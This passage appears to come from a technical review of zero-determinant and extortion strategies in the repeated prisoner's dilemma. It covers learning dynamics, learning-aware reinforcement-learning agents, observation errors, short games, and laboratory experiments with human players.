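*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* simulated two learners in a game where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. This game satisfies Chen and Zinger's condition, so a learner facing a fixed extortioner would keep improving until it reached its highest possible payoff against that opponent. Both players began with random memory-one strategies. Each repeatedly tried a nearby strategy and kept it if it raised its own payoff, until neither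 had accepted a change in 10,000 attempts. Of 100,000 pairs, about 6 percent ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the others ended in mutual defection. Pairs that started out always defecting never stopped, because cooperating with someone who always defects only loses a point, and neither player gains by switching to a strategy that rewards cooperation.

The simulations then replaced one of the two learners with one who weighs fairness and efficiency. When the payoffs are far apart, she mostly accepts changes that narrow the gap. When they are close, she mostly accepts changes that raise the total. Most pairs now ended in mutual cooperation, although the other learner was as selfish as before. They also escaped from permanent defection. Payoffs are equal under permanent defection, so she looks for a higher total and begins to cooperate occasionally, even though this lowers her own payoff.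 Eventually she reaches a strategy that cooperates more when he does, which makes cooperation his best reply. He then learns to cooperate more because it raises his own payoff.

Her two goals partly serve the same purpose as the payoff relation that a zero-determinant player enforces. She keeps the payoffs roughly equal, so anything that helps him helps her. But this is not guaranteed at any given moment, and she can fall behind while the strategies are still changing. In exchange, she finds outcomes she did not plan for at the start. In a game where taking turns gives higher payoffs than steady cooperation, most pairs that included such a learner learned to alternate, whereas two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate at all.

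An agent can also learn to enforce a relation between the payoffs directly. McAvoy and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extended zero-determinant strategies to games whose payoffs change with the players' earlier actions. Their algorithm lets an agent find, from experience alone, a strategy that keeps the two payoffs equal or nearly equal. Again, when a selfish opponent raises his own payoff, he raises the agent's too. He may not find every such improvement, however, since Chen and Zinger's theorem does not cover these games, and Mirani and McAvoy thought a similar result was unlikely beyond quite restricted cases.

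The extortioner can also be the one who learns, while her opponent keeps a fixed strategy. Suppose that he plays a generous strategy with a factor of 3 and she can choose her extortion factor χ. Her payoff is (7χ − 1)/(3χ − 1), which is 2.5 at χ = 3, 2.6 at χ = 2 and 3 at χ = 1. She earns more by extorting less, so self-interest leads her to give up extortion. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, call a strategy with this effect unbending. They studied a learner who reacts only to her opponent's last move, and showed that a range of unbending strategies can steer her toward cooperation.

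This steering can fail too. In one example, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the fixed player always cooperates after mutual cooperation, two times in three after she alone defects, never after he alone defects, and one time in four after mutual defection. She would earn 2 a round by always cooperating. But if she starts out never cooperating after he defects, and cooperating less than a fifth of the time after he cooperates, her small improvements lead her to permanent defection, where she earns 1.29. Whichever player keeps a fixed strategy, the other's starting point can decide the outcome unless the fixed strategy enforces an upward-sloping line.

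### Agents trained against learners

Press and Dyson derived extortion strategies algebraically. Two groups of machine learning researchers have since trained agents that learned similar strategies without having the algebra built in.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues used the same game, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). One agent was a naive learner, which plays a batch of games, adjusts its strategy to earn more, and treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. The researchers trained the other, a learning-aware agent, to maximize its total payoff over the naive agent's whole learning period, so it gained by influencing what the naive agent learned. Both used memory-one strategies with an opening move, and the researchers calculated the payoffs exactly. The learning-aware agents came to extort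 the naive ones, forcing them into cooperation on unequal terms, even when they began as permanent defectors.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with neural networks that see the record of many past games and learn from actual play. These agents also exploited naive learners, but they changed their behavior over time. Early in the naive agent's training they reduced its rate of defection, and toward the end they took advantage of its cooperation. A zero-determinant player never changes its strategy. An agent that knows roughly how its opponent learns, and when the game will end, can do better by switching strategies at the right moment.

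When these agents met each other, the outcome depended on their training partners. Two learning-aware agents that had each learned to extort naive learners moved to cooperation when they trained against one another. Agents that trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware partners also learned to cooperate with other learning-aware agents. A group of only learning-aware agents, with no experience of naive learners, stayed in mutual defection. Agents had a reason to leave permanent defection because naive learners could be led, and they had a reason to stop extorting when they met other learning-aware agents, who could not be led.

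Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, trained their agent against a partner that approximates a best reply to the agent's current strategy. This partner is closer to the follower in a Stackelberg game than to a slow learner. Agents trained only this way resembled extortionate strategies. They took advantage of the partner's rationality and did not cooperate with copies of themselves. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, they defected first and then copied the opponent's last move. When the researchers also trained the agent against itself, it learned ordinary tit-for-tat.

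Extortion therefore also arises outside Press and Dyson's mathematical setup, when one side optimizes against a partner who responds to incentives and does not resist. It fades when the optimizing side has to get along with players like itself.

Other methods build in an assumption about how the opponent learns. LOLA, an algorithm that Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018, assumes that the opponent will take a few small gradient steps toward a higher payoff, and chooses the agent's strategy to account for them. The result depends heavily on the number of steps assumed. Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents using a version of LOLA cooperated when each looked only a few steps ahead. When they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both earned little. However, a policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead did extort a new naive learner.

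An opponent who learns better than the method assumes can exploit its user. Aghajohari and colleagues tested POLA, a successor to LOLA, in a game where two players collect coins on a small grid and can take coins meant for each other. Their opponent searched through possible continuations of the game before each move, which approximates a best reply. It earned more against the POLA agents by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a more capable optimizer can't exploit an extortioner this way, because everything the optimizer gains above 1 puts the extortioner further ahead.

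## Mistakes, misread moves and short games

A zero-determinant player can enforce her payoff relation against any opponent, but only if she sees his moves correctly and makes the moves she intends. The relation also applies to average payoffs over a long game. In practice, people press the wrong button, misread each other's moves and stop playing after a while.

The opponent's mistakes don't change the relation between the two players' payoffs. If he means to cooperate in every round against the extortioner with the rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), but defects by accident one time in ten, he averages 1.84 instead of 1.91, and she averages 3.53 instead of 3.73. Her gain above 1 is still exactly three times his, because making random mistakes is equivalent to playing a different strategy. The same holds if he misreads her moves or loses track of the game. Her own mistakes matter more, because they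 change the rule she plays.

### Tit-for-tat with misread moves

If a tit-for-tat player misreads her opponent's last move with probability ε, she cooperates with probability 1 − ε after he cooperated and with probability ε after he defected. Her actual rule is therefore (1 − ε, ε, 1 − ε, ε). A tit-for-tat player who reads every move correctly but chooses the wrong move with probability ε plays the same rule.

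Mamiya and Ichinose (2019), in *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors*, proved that this rule fixes an exact linear relation only if T + S = R + P. One can check this with Akin's lemma. The rule's four numbers are (−ε, ε − 1, 1 − ε, ε). The first and last, for the outcomes where the players made the same move, add up to zero, and so do the middle two, for the outcomes where one cheated the other. Any combination a·(her payoff) + b·(his payoff) + c adds up to (a + b)(R + P) + 2c over the matching outcomes and to (a + b)(T + S) + 2c over the cheating ones. These sums are equal, as the rule requires, only if R + P = T + S or a + b = 0. In the second case, the combination has the same value after mutual cooperation as after mutual defection, which would require −ε = ε and so no errors.

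The condition holds when each cooperative move costs the player 1 and gives the other player 2. The payoffs are then T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, and both sums equal 1. The new relation is

(1 − 4ε)(hers − ½) = (1 + 2ε)(his − ½).

With no errors, the equation gives equal payoffs. If she misreads one move in ten, her payoff is twice as far from ½ as his. Against an opponent who always cooperates, she defects by mistake in a fraction ε of rounds, and each mistake gives her 1 more and him 2 less. The payoffs become 1 + ε for her and 1 − 2ε for him, or 1.1 and 0.8 at 10 percent. Against an opponent who always defects, she gets −0.1 and he gets 0.2. She therefore earns more than a cooperator and less than a defector, though she intended equal payoffs. At ε = ¼ the left side of the equation is zero, so every opponent gets ½ and her strategy is an equalizer.

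At the usual payoffs, R + P is 4 and T + S is 5. Because these sums differ, a tit-for-tat player who misreads some moves does not enforce a linear relation between her payoff and her opponent's. If she misreads 10 percent of moves, she earns 3.2 and he earns 2.7 when he always cooperates, and she earns 0.9 and he earns 1.4 when he always defects. A straight line through those two results would give her 2.40 when he earns 2.25, but against an opponent who chooses by coin toss, both earn 2.25.

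### How far an uncorrected rule drifts

If an extortioner ignores her errors, the most her payoffs can stray from the intended relation is proportional to her error rate. The rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) is meant to make her average gain above 1 three times his. Misreading a share ε of his moves changes her chance of cooperating after any outcome by at most 9ε/26. Over a long game, her actual chance of cooperating in each round, minus 1 if she cooperated in the round before, averages zero. The same quantity under her intended rule therefore averages within 9ε/26 of zero. Multiplied by 26, that quantity is her gain above 1 in the previous round minus three times his, so her average gain stays within 9ε points of three times his, or 0.09 points if she misreads one move in a hundred. For an extortion factor of χ the limit is (2χ + 3)ε, so greedier extortioners can stray further.

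Her own mistaken moves do more harm. If she makes the wrong move at rate ε, her gain minus three times his can average anywhere from −26ε to 18ε. At an error rate of 1 percent, she averages 0.98 against an opponent who always defects and he averages 1.08, so she is no longer guaranteed to score at least as much as he does. The sharper rule (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) enforces the same relation and narrows the range to between −13ε and 5ε. It does not help against misreading, where the limit is 9ε for both rules.

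This gradual loss is milder than the effect of a mistake under grim trigger, where a single one ends cooperation for good. But only the relation between the payoffs degrades gradually, and the payoffs themselves can fall sharply. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes still earn equal payoffs, but much lower ones than they would without mistakes.

### Correcting for errors

A player who knows how often she errs can choose her intended rule so that the rule she plays, mistakes included, is zero-determinant. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) works out what she can still enforce when both players misread moves.

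Pure extortion is impossible at any error rate above zero. An extortioner must never cooperate after both players defect. But if she misreads her opponent's defection as cooperation, she believes that she alone defected, and after that outcome she has to cooperate some of the time to reward him. She could avoid this only by never cooperating after she defects, and then she would never reward him for cooperating in those rounds. Generous strategies fail for a similar reason. A generous player must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, but she sometimes misreads her opponent's cooperation as defection, which she has to punish.

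She can still enforce an upward-sloping relation between their payoffs, with a baseline between P and R. Hao and colleagues call this weak extortion. She gains χ points for each point the opponent gains, but she falls behind if his average drops below the baseline.

Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, derived exact limits. In their model, a player's payoff depends on her own move and on what she perceives, so errors can also change the average payoff from each pair of moves. They hold those averages fixed while varying the error rate. The table applies their formulas with average payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

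| Share of moves she misreads | Baselines available at χ = 3 | Payoffs at which an equalizer can hold him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 1% | 1.04 to 2.95 | 1.01 to 2.98 |
| 10% | 1.44 to 2.44 | 1.13 to 2.75 |
| 20% | None | 1.33 to 2.33 |

She cannot enforce a factor of 3 if she misreads more than one move in six. At two in seven, equalizers can set only one payoff, 1.67, and above that rate no equalizers exist.

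At a 10 percent error rate, a player who wants a factor of 3 can intend the rule (0.85, 0, 0.66, 0). Against an opponent who always cooperates, she then averages 3.57 and he averages 2.15, more than the 1.91 he would get from an extortioner who makes no mistakes. Against an opponent who always defects, she averages 0.93 and he averages 1.27. The correction is only as accurate as her estimate of her own error rate, but she doesn't need to know his, and it doesn't matter whether the two players tend to err in the same rounds.

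Errors also set a minimum for χ. At the usual payoffs, the minimum is 1 + 10ε/(2 − 7ε), which is 1.05 when ε is 1 percent, 1.77 at 10 percent and 4.33 at 20 percent. As errors increase, strategies that share payoffs almost equally therefore become unavailable before greedier ones do. In the game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the minimum is (1 + 2ε)/(1 − 4ε). Tit-for-tat produces exactly this factor by accident, so correcting it for errors could not bring its user closer to equal payoffs.

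Fairness deteriorates faster if misreading also reduces the payoff from cooperation. In one of Mamiya and Ichinose's examples, a player who mistakes her partner's cooperation for defection receives the payoff she would get if he had defected. When 20 percent of moves are misread, tit-for-tat enforces a payoff relation with a factor of 15.

Mamiya and Ichinose also searched for other kinds of strategy that enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs despite misread moves. They found only strategies that cooperate at the same rate after every outcome, such as always defecting. With these strategies, the player's payoff rises only when the opponent's falls, so the opponent has no reason to help her.

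Mamiya and colleagues note that a higher minimum factor weakens an adapting opponent's motive to cooperate, but they leave open whether he would still reach full cooperation. Chen and Zinger's theorem seems to answer this if the two players' misreadings are independent and payoffs depend on the real moves. In that case, her corrected rule is an ordinary zero-determinant rule with an upward-sloping line. His misreadings only mix his own probabilities of cooperating, so raising any of them still cannot lower his payoff.

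### Misjudged payoffs

A zero-determinant player needs the payoff table to build her rule, and she may have her opponent's payoffs wrong. If she is wrong only about their scale, for instance because every point is worth twice as much to him as she thinks, the relation between their payoffs is still a straight line, but with a different slope. With other errors, the relation is usually no longer a straight line.

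If being cheated is worth −1 to the opponent, and not the 0 that the extortioner assumed, her strategy with a factor of 3 still cheats an unconditional cooperator in 4 rounds out of 11. He now averages 1.55 while she still averages 3.73, so her gain above 1 is five times his. She would not notice the difference, because she sees his moves but not his payoffs. If being cheated is worth less than −2.5 to him, he earns less by always cooperating than by always defecting, so her strategy no longer gives him a reason to always cooperate, even if she plays it without error.

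Misjudgements on his side leave the relation alone. They affect whether he cooperates, and so where on the line the players end up.

*Positive and Negative Determinant Strategies in Repeated Games with Behavior-Value Inconsistency* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2026) studies games whose payoffs don't fit a fixed table because they depend on each player's inner attitude as well as on the moves. The attitude is either cooperative or uncooperative, and it can change from round to round in response to what both players do. A player suffers one psychological penalty for cooperating when his attitude is uncooperative and another for defecting when it is cooperative. Neither player sees the other's attitude.

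They prove that no zero-determinant strategy exists in this game. The opponent's real payoff after a given pair of moves depends on his attitude, but she must respond the same way whatever his attitude is, so her four numbers cannot match his payoffs in both cases.

She can enforce an inequality instead of an equation. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which she can keep a combination of the two averages above zero or below it, and so cap his payoff or stay ahead of him. If she has no such inner costs herself, she can also enforce an inequality with an ordinary equalizer whose target is 2. His payoff in the table then averages 2, and his inner costs can only lower it, so his real average is at most 2.

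Liu and colleagues argue that such strategies give better control than zero-determinant ones. That may be right for capping his payoff, but she needs more than a cap to encourage cooperation. Unlike an inequality, an equation guarantees that he gains whenever she does. How much this matters depends on the size of the inner costs. He incurs at most one of them per round, so if neither exceeds 0.1 points, his real average is at most 0.1 points below his average in the table.

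### The size of the error in a short game

Under Ueda's bound, the expected balance of the extortioner with the rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) stays within 26 points of zero. Over T rounds, her expected average gain above 1 therefore differs from three times her opponent's by at most 26/T. This limit is 0.43 points after 60 rounds and 0.05 after 500, and experimenters have used both lengths with human players.

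Luck has a larger effect than the opening move. If this extortioner plays 60 rounds against someone who always cooperates, she cooperates in 64% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The standard deviation of the average payoff per round is therefore about 0.36 points for him and 0.24 for her. The difference between her gain and three times his has a standard deviation of 1.3, three times the largest bias that the opening move can cause. After 500 rounds it is still nearly 0.5. With the sharper rule (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), the opening move and luck both have smaller effects, and the standard deviation after 60 rounds is about 0.8. In a match of ordinary length, an opponent could easily fail to notice that she is enforcing anything.

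The bound holds even if both players know which round is last, since it does not depend on what the opponent plans. A known last round does much more harm to equilibrium play, because it leads rational players to defect throughout. An opponent who knows that the extortioner will stick to her rule reasons differently. In the last round he defects, because she cannot respond. With two rounds left he also does better to defect, unless both defected in the previous round. With three or more rounds left, cooperating is his best move whatever has just happened, because she will have time to reciprocate. His best reply in a 60-round game is to cooperate 58 times and then defect twice. She would gain by abandoning her rule and defecting throughout the last few rounds, so the result depends on his believing that she won't.

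### Games that may end after any round

Theorists often model a short game as one that continues after each round with a fixed probability w. At w = 0.9, the game lasts ten rounds on average. The same mathematics applies to an endless game in which each round counts for a tenth less than the one before, which is why theorists call w the discount factor.

She can adjust her rule to enforce the relation exactly in expected payoffs. Her first move now matters, because it carries a share 1 − w of the game's total weight. Ichinose and Masuda (2018), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, showed that an extortioner must defect in the first round and a generous player must cooperate.

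To adjust, an extortioner opens with defection and divides each of her four cooperation probabilities by w. At w = 0.9, the rule (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) becomes (0.94, 0.56, 0.30, 0). The extra cooperation makes up for the opening defection, which her opponent might otherwise not have time to recover from. Against an opponent who always cooperates, the expected averages are again 3.73 for her and 1.91 for him.

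The division also shows why the game must not be too short. If she scales her reactions by a divisor D (26 in the original rule), her chance of cooperating after mutual cooperation is (1 − 4/D)/w, which is at most 1 only if D is at most 4/(1 − w). Her chance of cooperating after he cheats her is (1 − 13/D)/w, which is negative unless D is at least 13. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 9/13, the minimum that Dimou and McAvoy found by their general method.

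Ichinose and Masuda found that equalizers, extortioners and generous players all need the same minimum continuation probability. It is the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S), which is ½ at the usual payoffs. Grim trigger also needs a continuation probability of about ½ to sustain cooperation, so at these payoffs a game too short for zero-determinant strategies is also too short for the most severe equilibrium threat. Just above the minimum, only very large extortion factors are possible. The smallest possible factor falls to 1.83 when the game lasts five rounds on average and to 1.03 when it lasts a hundred.

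An equalizer can open with either move, but her choice changes the payoff she sets for her opponent. With w = 0.9 and the rule (0.74, 0, 0.74, 0.37), his expected average is 2 if she defects first and 2.3 if she cooperates first, a difference of 3 points over ten rounds. She can hold him at exactly 1 only if she opens with defection, and at 3 only if she opens with cooperation.

Errors and short games reinforce each other's effects. The next table gives the smallest χ that a player can enforce at the usual payoffs, calculated with the formula of Mamiya and colleagues.

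| Share of moves she misreads | Endless game | 20 rounds on average | 10 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 1.83 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 1.94 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 2.06 | 2.44 | 3.81 |
| 20% | 4.33 | 5.57 | 7.76 | 33.5 |

In a game of about ten rounds with one move in ten misread, she can't enforce a factor below 2.44, meaning that she gains at least 2.44 points for every point her opponent gains. A factor of 33.5 is almost useless to either player, because no payoff in the table is large enough for her to gain 33.5 points while he gains one. The two average payoffs then stay in a narrow band where his is close to the baseline, much as under an equalizer, so he has almost no reason to cooperate.

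## Experiments with human opponents

Experiments with people test two predictions. The first is that a zero-determinant player enforces a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, whoever the opponent is. The second is that the opponent then learns to cooperate fully, because doing so maximizes their own payoff. This second prediction depends on what people notice and care about. In the laboratory, the relation has held well, but opponents have often not cooperated fully.

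### Sixty students and four programs

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, ran the first published test. Sixty first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs, picked at random. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, with each point worth ten cents. The experimenters did not tell the students whether they faced a computer or each other, or how many rounds they would play.

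| Program | Rule | Students | Its payoff if the student always cooperates | Its actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion, χ = 3 | (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0) | 16 | 3.73 | 1.92 |
| Mild extortion, χ = 1.5 | (6/7, 0, 11/14, 0) | 14 | 3.31 | 2.08 |
| Mild generosity, χ = 1.5 | (1, 1/13, 1, 2/13) | 14 | 3 | 2.35 |
| Strong generosity, χ = 3 | (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11) | 16 | 3 | 2.37 |

The extortioners opened with defection and the generous programs with cooperation. Both types of program enforced their payoff relations. Students facing the strong extortioner earned €7.65 on average, or 1.28 points a round. They gained 0.28 above 1 point a round, while the program gained 0.92. The ratio of 3.3 is slightly above the intended 3, and an opening defection pushes the ratio up in a short game. Against the strong generous program, students fell 0.20 short of 3 points a round and the program fell 0.63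 short, a ratio of 3.1. Both extortioners earned significantly more than the students they faced, and both generous programs earned significantly less.

Contrary to the prediction of full cooperation, students cooperated in 34.2 percent of rounds against the extortioners and in 67.7 percent against the generous programs. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones, even though an extortioner with a fully cooperative opponent would have earned the most.

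The gap in cooperation widened during the game. Against generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 percent in the first ten rounds to 76 percent in the last ten. Against extortioners it rose from 30 to 40 percent, which could be chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

Money does not explain the difference, because the reward for cooperating was slightly larger against the strong extortioner. By always cooperating instead of always defecting, a student could raise his payoff from 1 to 1.91 against the extortioner and from 2.23 to 3 against the strong generous strategy.

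### Costly punishment

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the missing cooperation as punishment. Among students who faced the strong extortioner, for every ten percentage points less cooperation, the program earned €0.029 less per round and the student €0.011 less. Each cent a student gave up cost the extortioner about 2.6 cents, close to the ratio that experimenters typically set when they let people pay to fine one another.

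The resemblance is little evidence of the students' motives, because the payoff relation fixes the ratio. Against a program with a factor of 3, anything that lowers the student's average by one cent lowers the program's by about three, whether he means to punish it, has not worked out that cooperating would earn him more, or is inattentive. A student who defects against strong generosity causes the same threefold loss, even though there is no extortion to punish.

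A questionnaire gave better evidence of motive, with more than half of the participants reporting that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. Against a generous program, a student could both maximise his earnings and equalise the two payoffs by cooperating, but against an extortioner, the move that earned him the most also produced the most unequal result.

The students may simply have copied the program, which would take less insight. They cooperated in 81.1 percent of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22.0 percent after it had defected. Suppose a person cooperates at exactly those rates against any program, never learns, and has no view about fairness. One can calculate how often that person would cooperate in a long game with each program and compare the result with what the students did.

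| Program | Copying habit alone | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 33% | 29.6% |
| Mild extortion | 42% | 39.5% |
| Mild generosity | 60% | 64.8% |
| Strong generosity | 65% | 70.3% |

The copying habit reproduces most of the gap between extortionate and generous programs. If an extortioner defects and the other player cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in the next round only 54 to 79 percent of the time. It never cooperates after the other player defects, so an extortioner and a copier push each other toward defection. A generous program always reciprocates cooperation and sometimes cooperates after mutual defection, which gives a copier cooperative moves to copy.

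The calculation is partly circular, since the two percentages come from the same 60 students. It also predicts steady cooperation, so it cannot explain why cooperation rose against the generous programs. Still, people could have withheld much of their cooperation without recognising that anyone was extorting them. Hilbe and colleagues point out that an extortioner's bias emerges only over many rounds, not in any single move.

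### Did the students want only money?

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) reanalyzed these data, focusing on the two strong programs, where payoff and fairness conflict most. In the first three rounds, students cooperated 31.3 percent of the time against both. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4 percent of the time against the generous program and 33.3 percent against the extortionate one.

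The reanalysis compared these results with two simulated learners, one selfish and the other the fairness-minded learner discussed earlier. Each began by cooperating 35 percent of the time, whatever happened, and had 100 chances to try a slightly different strategy. The selfish learner came to cooperate with both programs. The fairness-minded one came to cooperate fully only with the generous program, as the students did. In the mild treatments, where extortion is less unfair, the difference in cooperation was smaller and not statistically significant.

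This is good evidence against selfish learners who can reliably tell whether a small change in strategy would earn them more. A learner who cares only about money but misjudges the results might also have stopped at 33 percent. The generous programs make that explanation less likely, because students learned to cooperate with them even though they offered no larger reward. But a selfish learner who starts by copying the program's moves would come to cooperate more with a generous program and continue to cooperate little with an extortioner, so the data do not settle the question.

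### Longer games and a declared computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the 2014 students had too little time to learn and might have behaved differently had they known that they faced a machine. They tested both possibilities with 256 students at Zhejiang University, who each played either the strong extortionate or the strong generous program. Half of the students played about 60 rounds and half about 500. To prevent a final round of defection, each game that reached its target length had a 90 percent chance of continuing after every round. Half of the students at each length were told that the opponent was a fixed computer program, and the others were told only that it was a fixed opponent. This gave eight groups of 32. All students had pen and paper to keep a record.

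| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not told | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| Told that it was a computer | No significant difference | Extortion earned more, 2.94 against 2.26 |

Extortion came out ahead only in the long game with disclosure. In that condition, students cooperated with the extortioner in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. The program's average payoff rose to 3.13 in the last 60 rounds, significantly above the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation. In every condition the payoffs followed the predicted lines.

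Even here, people cooperated less than the theory of the adapting opponent predicts. If they had cooperated fully, the extortioner would have earned 3.73. Its 3.13 represents 78 percent of the possible gain above 1, and its average over the whole game was still slightly below 3. Half of the extortionate programs earned more than 3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some people never became more cooperative, either because they did not see that it would benefit them or because they refused.

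Students who knew they faced a computer cooperated with the generous program about as often as with the extortioner, 65 percent of the time compared with 68 percent. At similar rates of cooperation the generous program earns less, because it bears most of any shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff. Individual students also varied much more against the generous program. A student who always defects against it still earns 2.23, and so has less reason to look for a better strategy than one who earns 1 by always defecting against the extortioner.

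### Slow learning or refusal

Slow learning alone does not explain these results. When people did not know they were playing a computer, extortion did worse in the longer game, and cooperation with the extortioner declined significantly over the 500 rounds. Unwillingness to accept unfair treatment from a presumed person explains this better. But it does not fully explain the 60-round games, in which people who knew they faced a computer still cooperated significantly less with the extortioner than with the generous program. The 2022 reanalysis states that this difference disappears once people know they face a computer, but this is true only of the long games.

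Both obstacles therefore seem to be real, and either one is enough to stop extortion. People who resent the opponent do not look for their best reply, and even those without resentment need a long time to find it. By the estimate given earlier, a learner who kept perfect records against this rule could detect the benefit of cooperating after about a dozen cooperative gestures, which fit easily into 60 rounds, but people with pen and paper took hundreds of rounds.

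A newer experiment supports the view that people are poor at finding a best reply even when fairness is irrelevant. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told people they would play a computer and explained its strategy, grim trigger. Each game continued with a fixed probability that the player knew. At the payoffs used, the best reply was to cooperate in every round if that probability was above one half, and to defect in every round if it was below.

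Only 1 to 3 percent of people in the three groups tested did this without exception, and only 3 to 8 percent did it at least 95 percent of the time. Between 40 and 54 percent cooperated at least once after they had defected, which could only lose them money because the computer would never cooperate again. Many others cooperated for a while and then defected in a round that they guessed would be the last, and this became more common with experience. People did respond to the incentives, though. In the student group that mostly played short games, first-round cooperation rose from 10 percent when the chance of another round was 0.1 to 76 percent when it was 0.7.

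Slips this common would permanently end cooperation with a grim-trigger player, whereas an extortioner could still resume it. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Hilbe and colleagues programmed grim trigger, tit-for-tat or always defect as a control, so their results cannot show that extortion earns more from people than those strategies do.

Disclosure also changed two things at once in the 2016 experiment. Students who were told that they faced a fixed program knew that no person was treating them unfairly, and that withholding cooperation would not teach the opponent a lesson. If the first matters, a human extortioner will meet resistance even when her strategy is known to be fixed, whereas if the second matters, she could succeed by proving that it is fixed. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found something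 similar to the latter in a trust game where partners could see a player's record. Wang and colleagues explicitly leave open whether playing a computer is the same as playing a person with a fixed strategy.

### A larger replication online

de Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, repeated the comparison of strong extortion and strong generosity with 321 Americans recruited online. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2, which are the usual ones with two points added, so the same rules enforce the same relations. Participants played only 20 rounds and believed that their opponents were other participants. They cooperated about 31 percentage points less often with the extortioner, and their cooperation fell faster over the game.

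The main aim was to test whether facial expressions alter the effect. Each program appeared as a virtual face that reacted to every outcome, either cooperatively (joy after mutual cooperation, regret after cheating) or competitively (the reverse). The cooperative face raised cooperation with the generous program but, at least over 20 rounds, made no detectable difference with the extortioner. People also rated the cooperative expressions as less genuine when they came from the extortioner.

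Before each new round, participants estimated how likely the opponent was to cooperate. These expectations statistically accounted for about two thirds of the difference between the programs, and reported joy accounted for the rest. Because de Melo and Terada did not directly manipulate expectations or joy, the analysis cannot establish that either caused the behavior. But the results fit the idea that many people defect against an extortioner because they expect defection, as a copier would, without calculating how the total is divided.

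### When people play each other

These results don't show that people themselves extort. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had 102 students in Kiel play in pairs for 49 rounds, with the payoffs from the 2014 experiment. In 15 pairs, there was no bonus. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player would receive €10 for earning at least 10 percent more than the partner, and both players knew who had been chosen. In another 18 pairs, either player could win that bonus.

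| | No bonus | Bonus for one player | Bonus for either player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds of mutual defection | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Average payoff per round, without the bonus | 2.31 | 1.89 | 1.90 |

Ten of the 18 players with an exclusive chance of the bonus earned it. Becks and Milinski identified extortion-like players in both bonus treatments and generous-like players in 9 of the 15 pairs without a bonus. The extortion-like players earned more than their partners. They earned less from the game than the generous-like players, but more once the €10 bonus was added.

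Their partners often defected in response, at a cost to themselves, but the extortion-like players did not relent. In the last 19 rounds they were no more willing to reciprocate cooperation than in the first 30, and where only one player could win the bonus, nearly all became less willing. An average player in that treatment earned about €9.30 from all 49 rounds, less than the bonus, which helps explain their persistence. These players were maximising something other than the payoff in the table, so their partners' defection took away little that they cared about, though it would have been a serious threat without the bonus.

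Afterwards, players rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Partners gave generous-like players an average rating of 2.0, and gave extortion-like players who alone had a chance of the bonus 5.1. The extortion-like players rated their partners 2.75, so they would have been happy to continue.

### Unequal power

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player a different advantage. The experiment divided 167 students into groups, in each of which a "double player" played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two "single players" for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, a third single player waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the double player could replace one of the active two with the waiting player. The other 17 groups had no third single player.

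Double players' power to replace single players gave single players an incentive to cooperate that the prisoner's dilemma itself lacks. When a single player had cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer, double players replaced them 51 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for more cooperative single players. In groups where double players had this power, they earned 2.43 points per interaction and single players earned 1.94, compared with 2.07 and 1.88 in groups without it.

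Hilbe and colleagues classified a double player as an extortioner if she cooperated at least 10 percent less than her partners and her least cooperative partner still earned less than her most cooperative one. Thirteen of the 29 double players with the power to replace met both conditions, compared with one of the 17 without it. The extortioners earned 2.71 per interaction and their partners 1.61, so the extortioners' gain above 1 was 2.8 times their partners' gain, close to the factor of the strong programs. Double players who did not extort earned 2.21, the same as their partners.

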